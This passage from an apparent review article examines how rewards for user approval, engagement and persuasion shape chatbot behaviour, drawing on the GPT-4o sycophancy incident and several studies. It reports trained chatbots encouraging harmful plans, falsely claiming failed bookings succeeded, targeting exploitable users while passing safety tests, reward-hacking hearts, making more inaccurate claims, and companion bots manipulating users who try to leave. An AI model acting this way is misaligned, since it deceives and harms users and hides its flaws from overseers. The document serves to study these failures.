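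In a fuller account a few days later, OpenAI listed the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of several changes, alongside changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and so probably amplified the shift. It still considers the thumbs data useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

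The covariance formula from the previous section shows how a new reward could do this. If the total reward is a weighted sum of a primary reward $r_1$ and a thumbs reward $r_2$, then its covariance with flattery $z$ is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2,\, z) = w_1\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_1, z) + w_2\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_2, z)$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the primary reward has a covariance of −0.2 with flattery and the thumbs reward has a covariance of 0.3. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the combined reward has a covariance of −0.10, so training makes flattery less common. With equal weights, the covariance is 0.05, so training makes flattery more common, although neither reward has changed.

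OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users before the release, and they seemed to like it. This was only weak reassurance, because such trials rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a flattering model can do well on all three. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. It later said this was the wrong decision.

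OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment by the company responsible, and it doesn't include an experiment that removed the thumbs reward and kept the other changes. The case is good evidence that a mixture of rewards meant to make a chatbot helpful can produce harmful flattery, but weaker evidence about how much the thumbs data contributed.

### Learning to exploit simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a chatbot would learn if user feedback were its only reward. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already gone through safety training, and repeated four steps:

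1. The chatbot talked to simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written their situations and opening messages.
2. A second language model took the user's point of view and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down examples.
4. They trained the chatbot on these examples with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), and the new version started the next round.

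Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains a model to make replies labeled good more likely and replies labeled bad less likely. It doesn't need comparisons between two replies to the same prompt, as most reward models do, so it suits the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single replies that companies get from users.

The researchers built four environments. In the first, therapy-talk, users described a harmful temptation and wanted encouragement. One user, a pharmacist who spent too much on lottery tickets, was thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy to buy more tickets. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and told her to keep an eye on the inventory so nobody would notice.

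In the booking-assistance setting, the chatbot tried to make a booking, such as a flight, with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error, and they tended to give low ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it hadn't tried to book, or to talk the user out of the trip.

In action-advice, simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and the users then did the harmful thing much more often. In political-questions, it learned to agree strongly with users' politics, however extreme.

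The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and kept getting worse. It also appeared when the researchers trained Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

### When only 2% of users are exploitable

In these first experiments, the chatbot could exploit every user's feedback. Williams and colleagues considered this especially unrealistic for therapy-talk, since many people would prefer honest advice. They therefore mixed exploitable users with others who rewarded appropriate replies. Even when only 2% were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while behaving well with nearly everyone else. It could tell the two groups apart by their background information, which described some users as gullible and others as independent.

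The KL-penalty formula from the previous section helps explain this. Its best solution for a given prompt, which here includes what the chatbot knows about the user, is the same however rare that prompt is. KTO is a different procedure, and a model may learn rare cases more slowly, but the same reasoning should apply. If the chatbot can recognise exploitable users, it can treat them badly without reducing the reward it gets from other users.

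If the model can't recognise exploitable users, the proportion of them matters a lot. Suppose encouraging a harmful plan gains 4 rating points from an exploitable user and loses 2 from anyone else. If a proportion $p$ of users are exploitable, the average gain is $4p - 2(1-p)$, which is positive only when $p$ is more than one third.

The chatbot was good at finding clues to which users it could exploit. In further experiments, half of the users were exploitable, and the researchers varied what set them apart from the rest. When the only difference was favourite colour, the chatbot learned to exploit users who liked red. It learned this faster than when the background information called users gullible, perhaps because that description made it more cautious. When both groups sent identical opening messages, so that the chatbot could only tell them apart later in the conversation, it behaved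 harmfully with 75% of the exploitable users and 20% of the rest.

Paid annotators are safer from this kind of targeting than users of a chatbot with a memory, which may have a lot of information about each user. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

### Attempts to prevent it

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety data to the training. Even when this made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in therapy-talk fell only a little. But the models' scores on safety tests improved, so a developer might wrongly conclude that the problem had gone away.

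They also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking-assistance task, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned instead to steer users away from booking at all. GPT-4o-mini was much worse at recognising this subtler behaviour.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change in the harmful models. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the trained chatbot scored about the same on them as the original. This makes sense, because a general test is unlikely to include the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

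### How realistic is the simulated feedback?

Parts of the setup were artificial. The booking tool always failed, and in the action-advice setting the researchers gave users who chose the harmful action a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. Williams and colleagues answer that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how common it would be. Their argument requires only a small group of real users who reward harmful replies, which seems plausible because people like validation and often rate a reply before they see its consequences. The booking example doesn't require unusual users, because anyone might press thumbs-up after a false confirmation.

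A bigger worry is that simulated ratings are much cleaner than real ones. In the experiment, every conversation received a rating, and exploitable users followed a consistent pattern. Real users often don't rate a conversation, and when they do, they may be reacting to a joke or a slow connection. If only 2% of them are exploitable, the useful signal in those users' ratings could be very weak. But a large company has far more conversations to learn from, and the experiment doesn't show which effect would matter more.

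Williams and colleagues had no real users in their study and cited the human evaluations by Wen and colleagues for support. That support is now weaker because the critique Carroll co-authored identified problems with the original training. The GPT-4o update is better evidence that user feedback can encourage flattery in practice, but OpenAI didn't report that the model had singled out vulnerable users.

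### Manipulation where nobody rewarded persuasion

The rewards in these cases measured helpfulness, apparent correctness or satisfaction, but they could still select for deception in Sober's sense. In booking-assistance, a false confirmation earned a good rating because the user believed it, and she would have rated it badly had she seen the error. The training therefore rewarded creating the false belief, although the researchers had asked only for a satisfaction score. Lying about a booking is also manipulation under the working definition from El-Sayed and colleagues, because it misrepresents information in a way that damages the user's decisions.

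It is harder to say whether the chatbot intended any of this. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it often justified deceiving users in the same way. They caution that this reasoning may not reflect how the model actually produces its reply.

The pharmacist's case involved less persuasion, because she already wanted to gamble and was looking for permission. A reward for convincing her that gambling was a good idea would have been small, since she nearly believed it already. The approval reward was large for exploiting her wish to gamble. Approval training has low selection specificity, but here it could teach a chatbot to do something worse than a reward for attitude change would have.

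## What does training for engagement teach a model?

Engagement training rewards a model according to what people do after reading its replies, so nobody has to judge whether the replies were good. This makes the data easy to collect in large amounts, but people continue conversations for many reasons, not only because the replies are good. If a chatbot explains a land tax so clearly that the user closes the app, an annotator would probably rate the reply highly, but a reward for continued conversation would be low because the user left.

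In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) found an early sign that users' behaviour doesn't always match their judgement of a model's replies. They let people chat with small dialogue models and vote replies up or down, then looked for signals in the conversations that could replace the votes. Laughter and positive sentiment from the user were associated with upvotes, but longer conversations weren't.

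The researchers then trained new models on the recorded conversations, with rewards for several of these signs. The best of these models drew more laughter and warmer messages from new users than the original model, but users rated them lower. The highest-rated one scored 12.2 out of 35, compared with 16.0 for the original. The trained models repeated themselves more, perhaps because there was so little data. Another model, which was rewarded for asking questions and trained without a KL penalty, learned to produce only questions.

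### When does keeping someone talking count as influence?

Staying in a conversation is an action, so even a joke that makes the user stay is persuasion in El-Sayed and colleagues' broad sense. Such a joke is little cause for concern. There is more cause if the chatbot tells the user that one objection to the land tax changes everything and asks whether she wants to hear it, when it could simply have told her the objection.

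Researchers who study chatbot design differ on when encouraging engagement becomes manipulative. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) discusses designs that maximise the time people spend on a service against their will. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) cites a definition of "dark patterns" that covers designs that benefit the designer at the expense of the user's welfare, whatever the designer intended. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of chatbot behaviour, checks for tactics that prolong a chat beyond what the user asked for, including cliffhangers and making the user feel guilty about being away.

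These standards can conflict. A lonely user might ask a companion chatbot to beg her to stay, and the begging might be bad for her even though she wanted it. Goodbyes are easier to judge, because the user has just said she wants to leave. An engagement reward measures none of these standards. If it counts messages, it has the same value whether she stayed because of a joke or because she felt guilty.

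### Selecting replies that keep users chatting

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company selected replies for engagement. The company built the chatbot from GPT-J, a fairly small language model, and trained it further on novels because ordinary conversation data had made it bland.

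The researchers used records from the app to train reward models to predict different events, including that the user would keep writing and that she wouldn't press the button that asks for a new version of the reply. For the first event, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least one message after it in the simplest version, or at least two in a later version. The system then used best-of-n selection to choose among four candidate replies.

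In a 30-day test, Irvine and colleagues assigned groups of new users to different reward models or to none. The table shows the changes relative to the group with no reward model. The margin of error for the retention figures is about 4.5 points.

| Event the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
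| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward for continued writing produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. So conversation length and retention are different kinds of engagement, and a developer who selects for longer chats may get less of the retention that the company presumably wants. Users' star ratings, which are closer to approval, were less useful for lengthening conversations. In a separate test, a reward model that predicted a rating of at least three stars out of four lengthened conversations by 9.8%.

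Choosing from more candidates lengthened conversations further, by 6.9% with 8 candidates and 13.6% with 16, compared with 4. This fits the earlier calculation for normally distributed scores, where the best of 4, 8 and 16 draws is on average 1.03, 1.42 and 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so each doubling adds a similar amount. The company stayed with 4 because more candidates cost more and slow the chatbot down. Adding a two-second delay shortened conversations by 6.1%.

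The randomised comparisons are good evidence that this kind of selection works, but the paper is rough. Irvine and colleagues claim in the abstract that conversations became up to 70% longer, but the largest gain in the experiments is 54%, part of which came from switching to a different version of GPT-J. A few results still have an "X" where a number should be. They also didn't analyse the content of the selected replies, which is a bigger gap for the question of manipulation, because users may have stayed for better stories or because of cliffhangers and guilt.

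### A reward for hearts

Han and colleagues at Meta did look at the text. They tested their heart-emoji reward on live users, with at least a million prompts for each version of the chatbot. Hearts became 9.7% more common when the reward had a weight of 0.1, and 28% more common at a weight of 0.3. Users originally gave a heart to about one reply in a thousand, so these large relative gains are small in absolute terms.

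The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. But its helpfulness score fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one, and safety scores got somewhat worse. Users rarely give hearts to refusals, even when the chatbot is right to refuse.

The chatbot also learned to say goodbye more often. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.0% at the lower weight and 2.8% at the higher weight. In some conversations, the version trained at the higher weight said goodbye in reply after reply, even though the user hadn't tried to leave. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, scoring well on a reward in a way its designers didn't want.

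This seems to happen because people often give a heart as they end a pleasant chat. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart. The goodbyes themselves may have had little effect on whether people gave hearts, but the reward model learned the correlation and gave such replies higher scores. In Sober's terms, the training then selected *for* goodbyes, whether or not they cause anyone to press the heart.

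Judging by this result, engagement training doesn't always make chatbots clingy. Although hearts are linked to retention, the trained chatbots ended conversations too early and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

### Why clicks are closer to persuasion

Meta has also used reinforcement learning on a model that rewrites advertisements. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, collected about 7 million pairs of ads that differed only in their main text, and trained a reward model to predict which text in each pair had the higher click rate. The reward model was right about 57% of the time on new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. They then trained a Llama 2 model on this reward, with a KL penalty and a length penalty.

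The researchers gave the resulting model, AdLlama, to about half of 34,849 US advertisers for ten weeks. The others got a model that had only learned to imitate good examples. Click rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama, roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The difference is statistically significant, but not overwhelmingly so (p = 0.03). Advertisers also created 18.5% more versions of their ads with AdLlama, which suggests they liked what it wrote.

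The model could also exploit this reward. If training went on too long, the predicted click rate kept rising while the text became irrelevant or repetitive. Jiang and colleagues therefore checked the model against a second reward model and a small set of human preferences, and kept a version from before the text got worse. Advertisers also had to choose a text before anyone saw it.

A click is recorded behaviour, like a heart or another message. But an ad is meant to produce a particular action, and the survey *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023) describes attractive text as a means of persuading people to click. Rewarding a model for clicks therefore rewards persuasion more directly than rewarding it for continued chat, which it can achieve by being pleasant to talk to.

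A reward for clicks still doesn't directly reward persuading people to buy. Jiang and colleagues say that purchases are the real goal but are too rare to give a clear signal. Someone may click out of curiosity, without believing anything in the ad or wanting the product, so a misleading promise could earn a click as easily as an accurate one. The study measured clicks, views and advertisers' use of the tool, but not accuracy. El and Zou's social-media experiment, covered later, looked directly at misconduct.

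### Companions that resist goodbyes

The clearest examples of chatbots discouraging people from leaving come from companion apps, which offer friendship or romance. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user 200 times per app, each time exchanging four messages with the companion and then saying goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the companions' answers.

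In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of answers used tactics classed as emotional manipulation. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had no such answers. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, which a human friend might also do innocently. Other answers were harder to excuse, such as one companion's claim that it existed only for the user and needed her, and another's description of grabbing the user by the arm.

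De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such messages keep people chatting. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. Those who received an ordinary farewell stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. Those who received "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four replies, including the one about grabbing an arm, also kept people longer than the ordinary farewell.

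Curiosity explained part of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five manipulative replies. Many people were being polite. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. In about three quarters of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the user repeated that she wanted to leave. A reward for continued conversation would count these angry and polite messages as successes.

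A reward for return visits might discourage some of these tactics. In another experiment, people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating was 70 out of 100 when the companion said it needed the user, compared with 46 for a neutral reply. The "one more thing" message, which appeals to curiosity, scored no higher than the neutral reply. If real users behave the same way, rewarding return visits would penalise neediness but not the appeal to curiosity, which was the most effective tactic for keeping people talking.

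*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) examines longer relationships through interviews with 16 people who had been in a romance with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Most also shared parts of their chats. Companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and begged for love, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The study can't show how common such messages are, because the sample is small and the researchers recruited some participants who had posted about their experiences.

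### Did engagement training cause it?

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to keep users, and they point to the profit motive. De Freitas and colleagues say the contrast with Flourish supports the idea that a company's aims shape its app. Both explanations are plausible, but neither team had access to the training, and Flourish differs from the other apps in many ways.

The behavior could have other causes. Lovers in fiction often beg each other to stay, so a model could pick this up from pretraining or from further training on novels. A character's description might also call for a jealous boyfriend. Instructions can produce such behavior without any new training. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, gave GPT-4o hidden aims, one of which was to make users emotionally dependent on it. Across five kinds of harmful aim, 5 to 10 exchanges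 moved users' beliefs by about 10 points out of 100 in the intended direction.

The best reason to suspect engagement training is how Chai labelled its data. Suppose a reply counts as engaging only if the user sends at least two more messages. When a user says goodbye, a kind farewell will usually be labelled 0 because the user leaves, while a reply like "One more thing" will often be labelled 1. With millions of conversations to learn from, a reward model could easily learn the difference, so the system has an incentive, in Carroll and colleagues' sense, to obstruct goodbyes.

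However, best-of-4 selection can pick a clingy reply only if the chatbot writes one among its four candidates. Chai also had the lowest rate of the five apps that used manipulative farewells, which is weak evidence against the idea that rewarding continued conversation is their main cause. The evidence is weak because Chai may have changed its system by the time of the audit, and the other apps may have used similar rewards.

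A direct test would be to train copies of one chatbot with and without a reward for continued conversation, give them the same characters, and say goodbye to each. Han and colleagues came closest, since their chatbots differed only in the weight on hearts, but their reward favoured ending the conversation. There is good evidence that some companion chatbots obstruct goodbyes and that this keeps people talking, but only indirect evidence that engagement training taught them to do it.

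### What developers say about engagement

Irvine and colleagues at Chai called engagement and entertainment the critical property to optimise in a social chatbot. They planned to use reinforcement learning next, repeatedly retraining the model on users' latest conversations. They assumed that people talk for longer when they find the replies captivating, but the farewell experiments show that this isn't always true.

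Han and colleagues at Meta were more careful. They describe hearts as a proxy for satisfaction, and say that developers should weigh a model's predicted hearts in release decisions only alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. They also list retention, engagement and trust as targets for future work, but warn that long-term outcomes such as retention are harder to predict from a reply. As research papers, these show what the companies have tried or considered, but not what they optimise their chatbots for today.

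Jiang and colleagues suggest using their method beyond advertising, for example in personalised emails, customer support and public campaigns about vaccination. A vaccination campaign could reward the model for clicks on a booking page. Rewarding it for changes in people's views of vaccines instead would be attitude-change training.

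## What happens when replies are selected for attitude change measured in people?

A developer who wants to reward persuasion directly can ask people for their opinion before and after they talk to a chatbot. This takes a lot of participants' time, because each conversation lasts several minutes and gives only one measurement. The largest collection of these measurements comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who released their study as a preprint in July 2025 and published it in *Science* that December.

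The study consisted of three experiments with 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. They were UK adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant rated their agreement with a political position on a 0–100 scale, exchanged between 2 and 10 messages with a language model, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations covered 707 issues, such as whether police should use live facial recognition in public.

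The researchers told the model which position to argue for and gave it one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or presenting evidence. They measured persuasion by comparing people's final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. For example, if the treatment group averaged 58 and the control group averaged 50, the effect would be 8 points.

A fixed 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by about 3 points more. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. A reward based on the rating straight after the chat would also count the part of the effect that fades.

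### Copying persuasive conversations and choosing persuasive replies

Hackenburg and colleagues used these measurements in two ways. One was supervised fine-tuning, in which they trained the chatbot to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first experiment.

The other was the reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations. It chose among 12 candidate replies at each turn in the second experiment and 20 in the third. If our user asked about the land tax, the candidates might include a general explanation and a reply full of figures from cities that tax land. The system would send the reply with the figures if the reward model predicted it would change her attitude more.

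The experiments used best-of-n selection, which can only pick tactics that the chatbot already uses fairly often. Reinforcement learning could gradually make a rare tactic common, so the experiments may understate what a model would learn if developers trained it on the same reward.

The researchers tried each method alone and both together on two Llama 3.1 models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 405 billion. Both models had already learned to chat from 100,000 ordinary conversations. Without either method, they moved opinions by 7.3 points on average. The table shows the average change that each method made.

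| Method | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |

The reward model made the chatbots about a third more persuasive and slightly less accurate. Fine-tuning made them more accurate but had no reliable effect on persuasion. Neither method detectably changed how well the other worked.

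Imitating persuasive conversations didn't help, probably because one person's change of opinion is a very noisy measure of how persuasive the conversation was. Some people change their ratings a lot whatever the model writes, so many of the "highly persuasive" conversations were probably ordinary ones with persuadable people. The reward model's training data was equally noisy, but there was far more of it, and the model compared new candidate replies at every turn.

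The gain in accuracy may also have little to do with persuasion. Most of the persuasive conversations in the first experiment were with GPT-4o, which made accurate claims more often than the small Llama model did. Fine-tuning could have taught the Llama models to write more like GPT-4o in general.

### How much did stronger models gain?

According to the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, the reward model raised the small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In a University of Oxford announcement, Kobi Hackenburg says that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems".

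That wording is a little misleading, because fine-tuning the small model on persuasive conversations had no reliable effect. The improvement came from a reward model that was a version of GPT-4o. The chatbot might fit on a laptop, but anyone copying the method would also need a good reward model and the human data to train it.

The gains were much smaller for models that had already been through a company's full training. In the second experiment, the reward model made no difference on average to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 (−0.08 points). In the third, which used more candidates and added Grok-3, it added 0.80 points. The average gain across both experiments was 0.63 points, on top of a baseline of 9.8.

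Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model selects among candidates that differ less. This fits the earlier worked example, in which the gain from selection is proportional to the spread in persuasive effect among the candidates. If the reward model predicted opinions equally well for both kinds of model, the fall in the gain from 2.32 to 0.63 points would mean that the spread was roughly a quarter as large.

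The researchers think their method could do better. The candidate replies at each turn all followed the same strategy. When the strategy was storytelling, for example, the reward model could pick the best story but couldn't switch to presenting evidence. Giving reward models personal information about the participant made little difference.

### Why did more facts go with more persuasion?

The most persuasive strategy was to give people a lot of information. It moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to people's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing both did worse than that simple instruction, although both strategies have good support from research on human persuaders.

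To measure how much information the models gave, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to find every checkable factual claim in the conversations, a total of 466,769. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim per conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, but the uncertainty interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so the relationship could be much weaker or stronger. The researchers estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions they tested.

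The number of claims explains much less of the reward model's effect with the Llama models. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. This calculation is rough, because a strategy that calls for evidence also changes other things about a conversation. But it suggests that the reward model mostly selected for something else, perhaps better-chosen facts or replies that dealt more directly with the person's last message.

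These findings are partly reassuring, because the models didn't need to exploit people's loyalties or fears to change their minds, and relevant facts are what El-Sayed and colleagues' working definition of rational persuasion requires. However, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when it used the information strategy. In an average nine-minute conversation, that is more than one claim every 22 seconds. Hardly anyone could check claims at that rate, so most people would have to take them on trust.

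### Are false claims a means of persuasion or a by-product?

The claims also weren't always accurate. The researchers had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate each claim from 0 to 100, and 81% of all the claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, the model's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

The more persuasive messages tended to be less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o used the information strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used the other strategies. In the second experiment, the figures for GPT-4.5 were 56% and 70%. OpenAI's newer training may have had a similar effect, since the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive and less accurate than the August 2024 version.

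Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, strategy and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average conversation. The model would make 22.5 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16%, which is roughly seven inaccurate claims instead of one.

One possible explanation is that false claims persuade people better than true ones, because a model can invent exactly the evidence its argument needs. A reward for attitude change would then select *for* false claims in Sober's sense. Another is that claims of any kind persuade people, and models may make more mistakes when they produce more claims. False claims would then be a by-product, like the green balls in Sober's toy, which reach the bottom only because they are small.

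The researchers tried to separate these explanations by telling the large Llama model to make up evidence whenever this would be more persuasive than the truth. They assigned 1,840 participants to this version and 961 to the same model with the ordinary information strategy. The model told to fabricate was 0.73 points less persuasive, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Judging from the reported p-value, the instruction is unlikely to have increased persuasion by more than about 0.3 points.

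Hackenburg and colleagues take this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product. But the evidence is weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 percentage points. With so small a difference, the experiment could hardly have detected whether false claims are more persuasive. It shows that telling this model to lie didn't make it more persuasive, but leaves open whether lies persuade. A better test would compare models that differ much more in how often they fabricate.

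The researchers also compared all the conditions in each experiment with a regression of this form:

$$\text{attitude change} = a + b \times \text{(all claims)} + c \times \text{(inaccurate claims)}$$

The coefficient $c$ measures how persuasion changes when more of the claims are inaccurate but the total number of claims stays the same. It wasn't significantly above zero in any experiment, so there was no sign that replacing a true claim with a false one makes a conversation more persuasive.

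Adding a false claim, unlike replacing a true claim with a false one, increases the total number of claims. If $c$ is zero, an extra false claim adds $b$ to the attitude change, as much as an extra true claim does. A model with no true claims left to make could then still increase attitude change by inventing a false one. If $c$ is negative, a false claim adds less than a true one, but it still increases attitude change as long as $b$ is larger than the size of $c$.

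So even if false claims are a by-product, in the sense that they persuade no better than true ones, they could still help the model change people's minds. A reward that measures only attitude change doesn't penalize a claim for being false. If a developer banned false claims, the loss in persuasion would depend on how easily the model could replace them with true ones.

A claim can also be inaccurate because the model reproduced a figure incorrectly or used an outdated one, and the accuracy rating doesn't distinguish these mistakes from fabrications. The fall of 2.22 points under the reward model is reasonable evidence that selecting for attitude change lowered accuracy in the Llama models, but it isn't evidence that the reward model selected for invented evidence in particular.

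### A smaller study with a different result

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found a benefit from fine-tuning on persuasive texts but none from training on measured attitude change. The researchers started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to make texts more persuasive when instructed, so they fine-tuned it on web pages about conspiracy theories, which made it comply.

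They then fine-tuned it on arguments from a dataset that Anthropic released in 2024. The dataset records how far people agreed with a claim before and after reading an argument for it. For the last stage, the researchers paired arguments for the same claim when one had changed people's ratings by over two points more than the other.

The model learned from these pairs by preference optimisation, which doesn't need a separate reward model. The version they used, Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), minimises the average over all pairs of

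$$\left( \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} - \frac{1}{2\tau} \right)^2$$

Here $y_w$ is the more persuasive argument, $y_l$ is the less persuasive one, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage. Training makes $y_w$ more likely relative to $y_l$ until the logarithm of their probability ratio has risen by the target amount, $1/(2\tau)$. If $\tau$ is 0.5, the target is 1, so $y_w$ becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to $y_l$ as it was before.

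In a test of the models, 835 US adults read short texts on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation, and rated their agreement before and after each text. The models tailored their texts to each reader's background and values. The control group read a single sentence that stated the position without arguing for it.

| Source of the texts | Participants | Average change in agreement |
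|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence | 156 | 0.056 |
| Model trained on conspiracy pages | 164 | 0.103 |
| The same, plus fine-tuning on arguments | 175 | 0.178 |
| The same, plus preference optimisation | 176 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |

Fine-tuning on arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimisation added a further 0.03, which wasn't statistically significant. With groups of this size, its true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations. Dalmiere and colleagues warn that their result doesn't show that the two models are equally persuasive.

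The study has other limitations. The researchers didn't preregister it, which they attribute to an oversight. They say they settled the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, but readers can't check this. The preference pairs also came from the same dataset as the fine-tuning examples, so the model had probably already trained on many of the winning arguments and may have had little left to learn from them.

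Preference optimisation may also have barely changed the model. Its learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, was a tenth of the lowest rate the researchers tried when fine-tuning on arguments. They chose training settings by asking another language model whether the outputs were coherent, not by looking for the most persuasive results.

The result for GPT-4 is odd too. Its texts were no more effective than a neutral sentence, even though it was instructed to persuade and had information about the reader. In the UK experiments, a fixed text by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points. The difference could come from the issues, the prompt or how the American study measured attitudes, but it makes the ranking in the table harder to trust.

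### Why do the studies disagree about which stage matters?

The studies disagree partly because they fine-tuned on different kinds of data. Hackenburg and colleagues chose conversations after which people had changed their minds. Dalmiere and colleagues don't mention choosing arguments by their effect at this stage, so their model seems to have copied weak arguments along with strong ones. Only their preference stage trained the model for attitude change, so the gain from fine-tuning shows that imitating argumentative writing can make a model more persuasive, but not that rewarding attitude change does.

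The starting models also differed. The Llama models in the UK study were ordinary chatbots with instructions on how to persuade, so they could already argue reasonably well, and imitation may have improved them little. The model in the American study had just learned to write like a conspiracy website. Fine-tuning it on orderly arguments about ordinary topics may have mostly reversed the effects of that training. The American study didn't test the original Llama model, so it can't show whether the fine-tuned model was more persuasive than the original.

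The amount of data probably matters too. The reward model was trained on 56,283 conversations, while the Anthropic dataset has only 1,294 arguments about 56 claims, according to *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025), which also used it. The reward model could also select a new reply after each message from the participant, whereas readers in the American study got a fixed text that couldn't be adapted to their objections.

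The UK study is much stronger evidence on the effects of selecting for attitude change, because it was larger and also measured accuracy. The American study is still a useful warning that training on measured attitude change doesn't automatically work, particularly with a small dataset. It doesn't help explain the loss of accuracy, because the researchers measured only how far people's opinions moved.

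### Persuading people who didn't ask for it

The models in both studies had instructions to persuade. Chang and colleagues asked whether a model trained on persuasion would also try to persuade people without such an instruction. They removed the 280 arguments in the Anthropic dataset that used deception and fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rest, which covered fairly harmless topics.

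They then tested the model on claims from six categories. A simulated user said she doubted a claim, and another language model judged whether the chatbot's first reply tried to convince her of it. The table shows how often the chatbot tried to do so in five of the categories.

| Type of claim | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Controversial views | 78% | 77% |
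| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |

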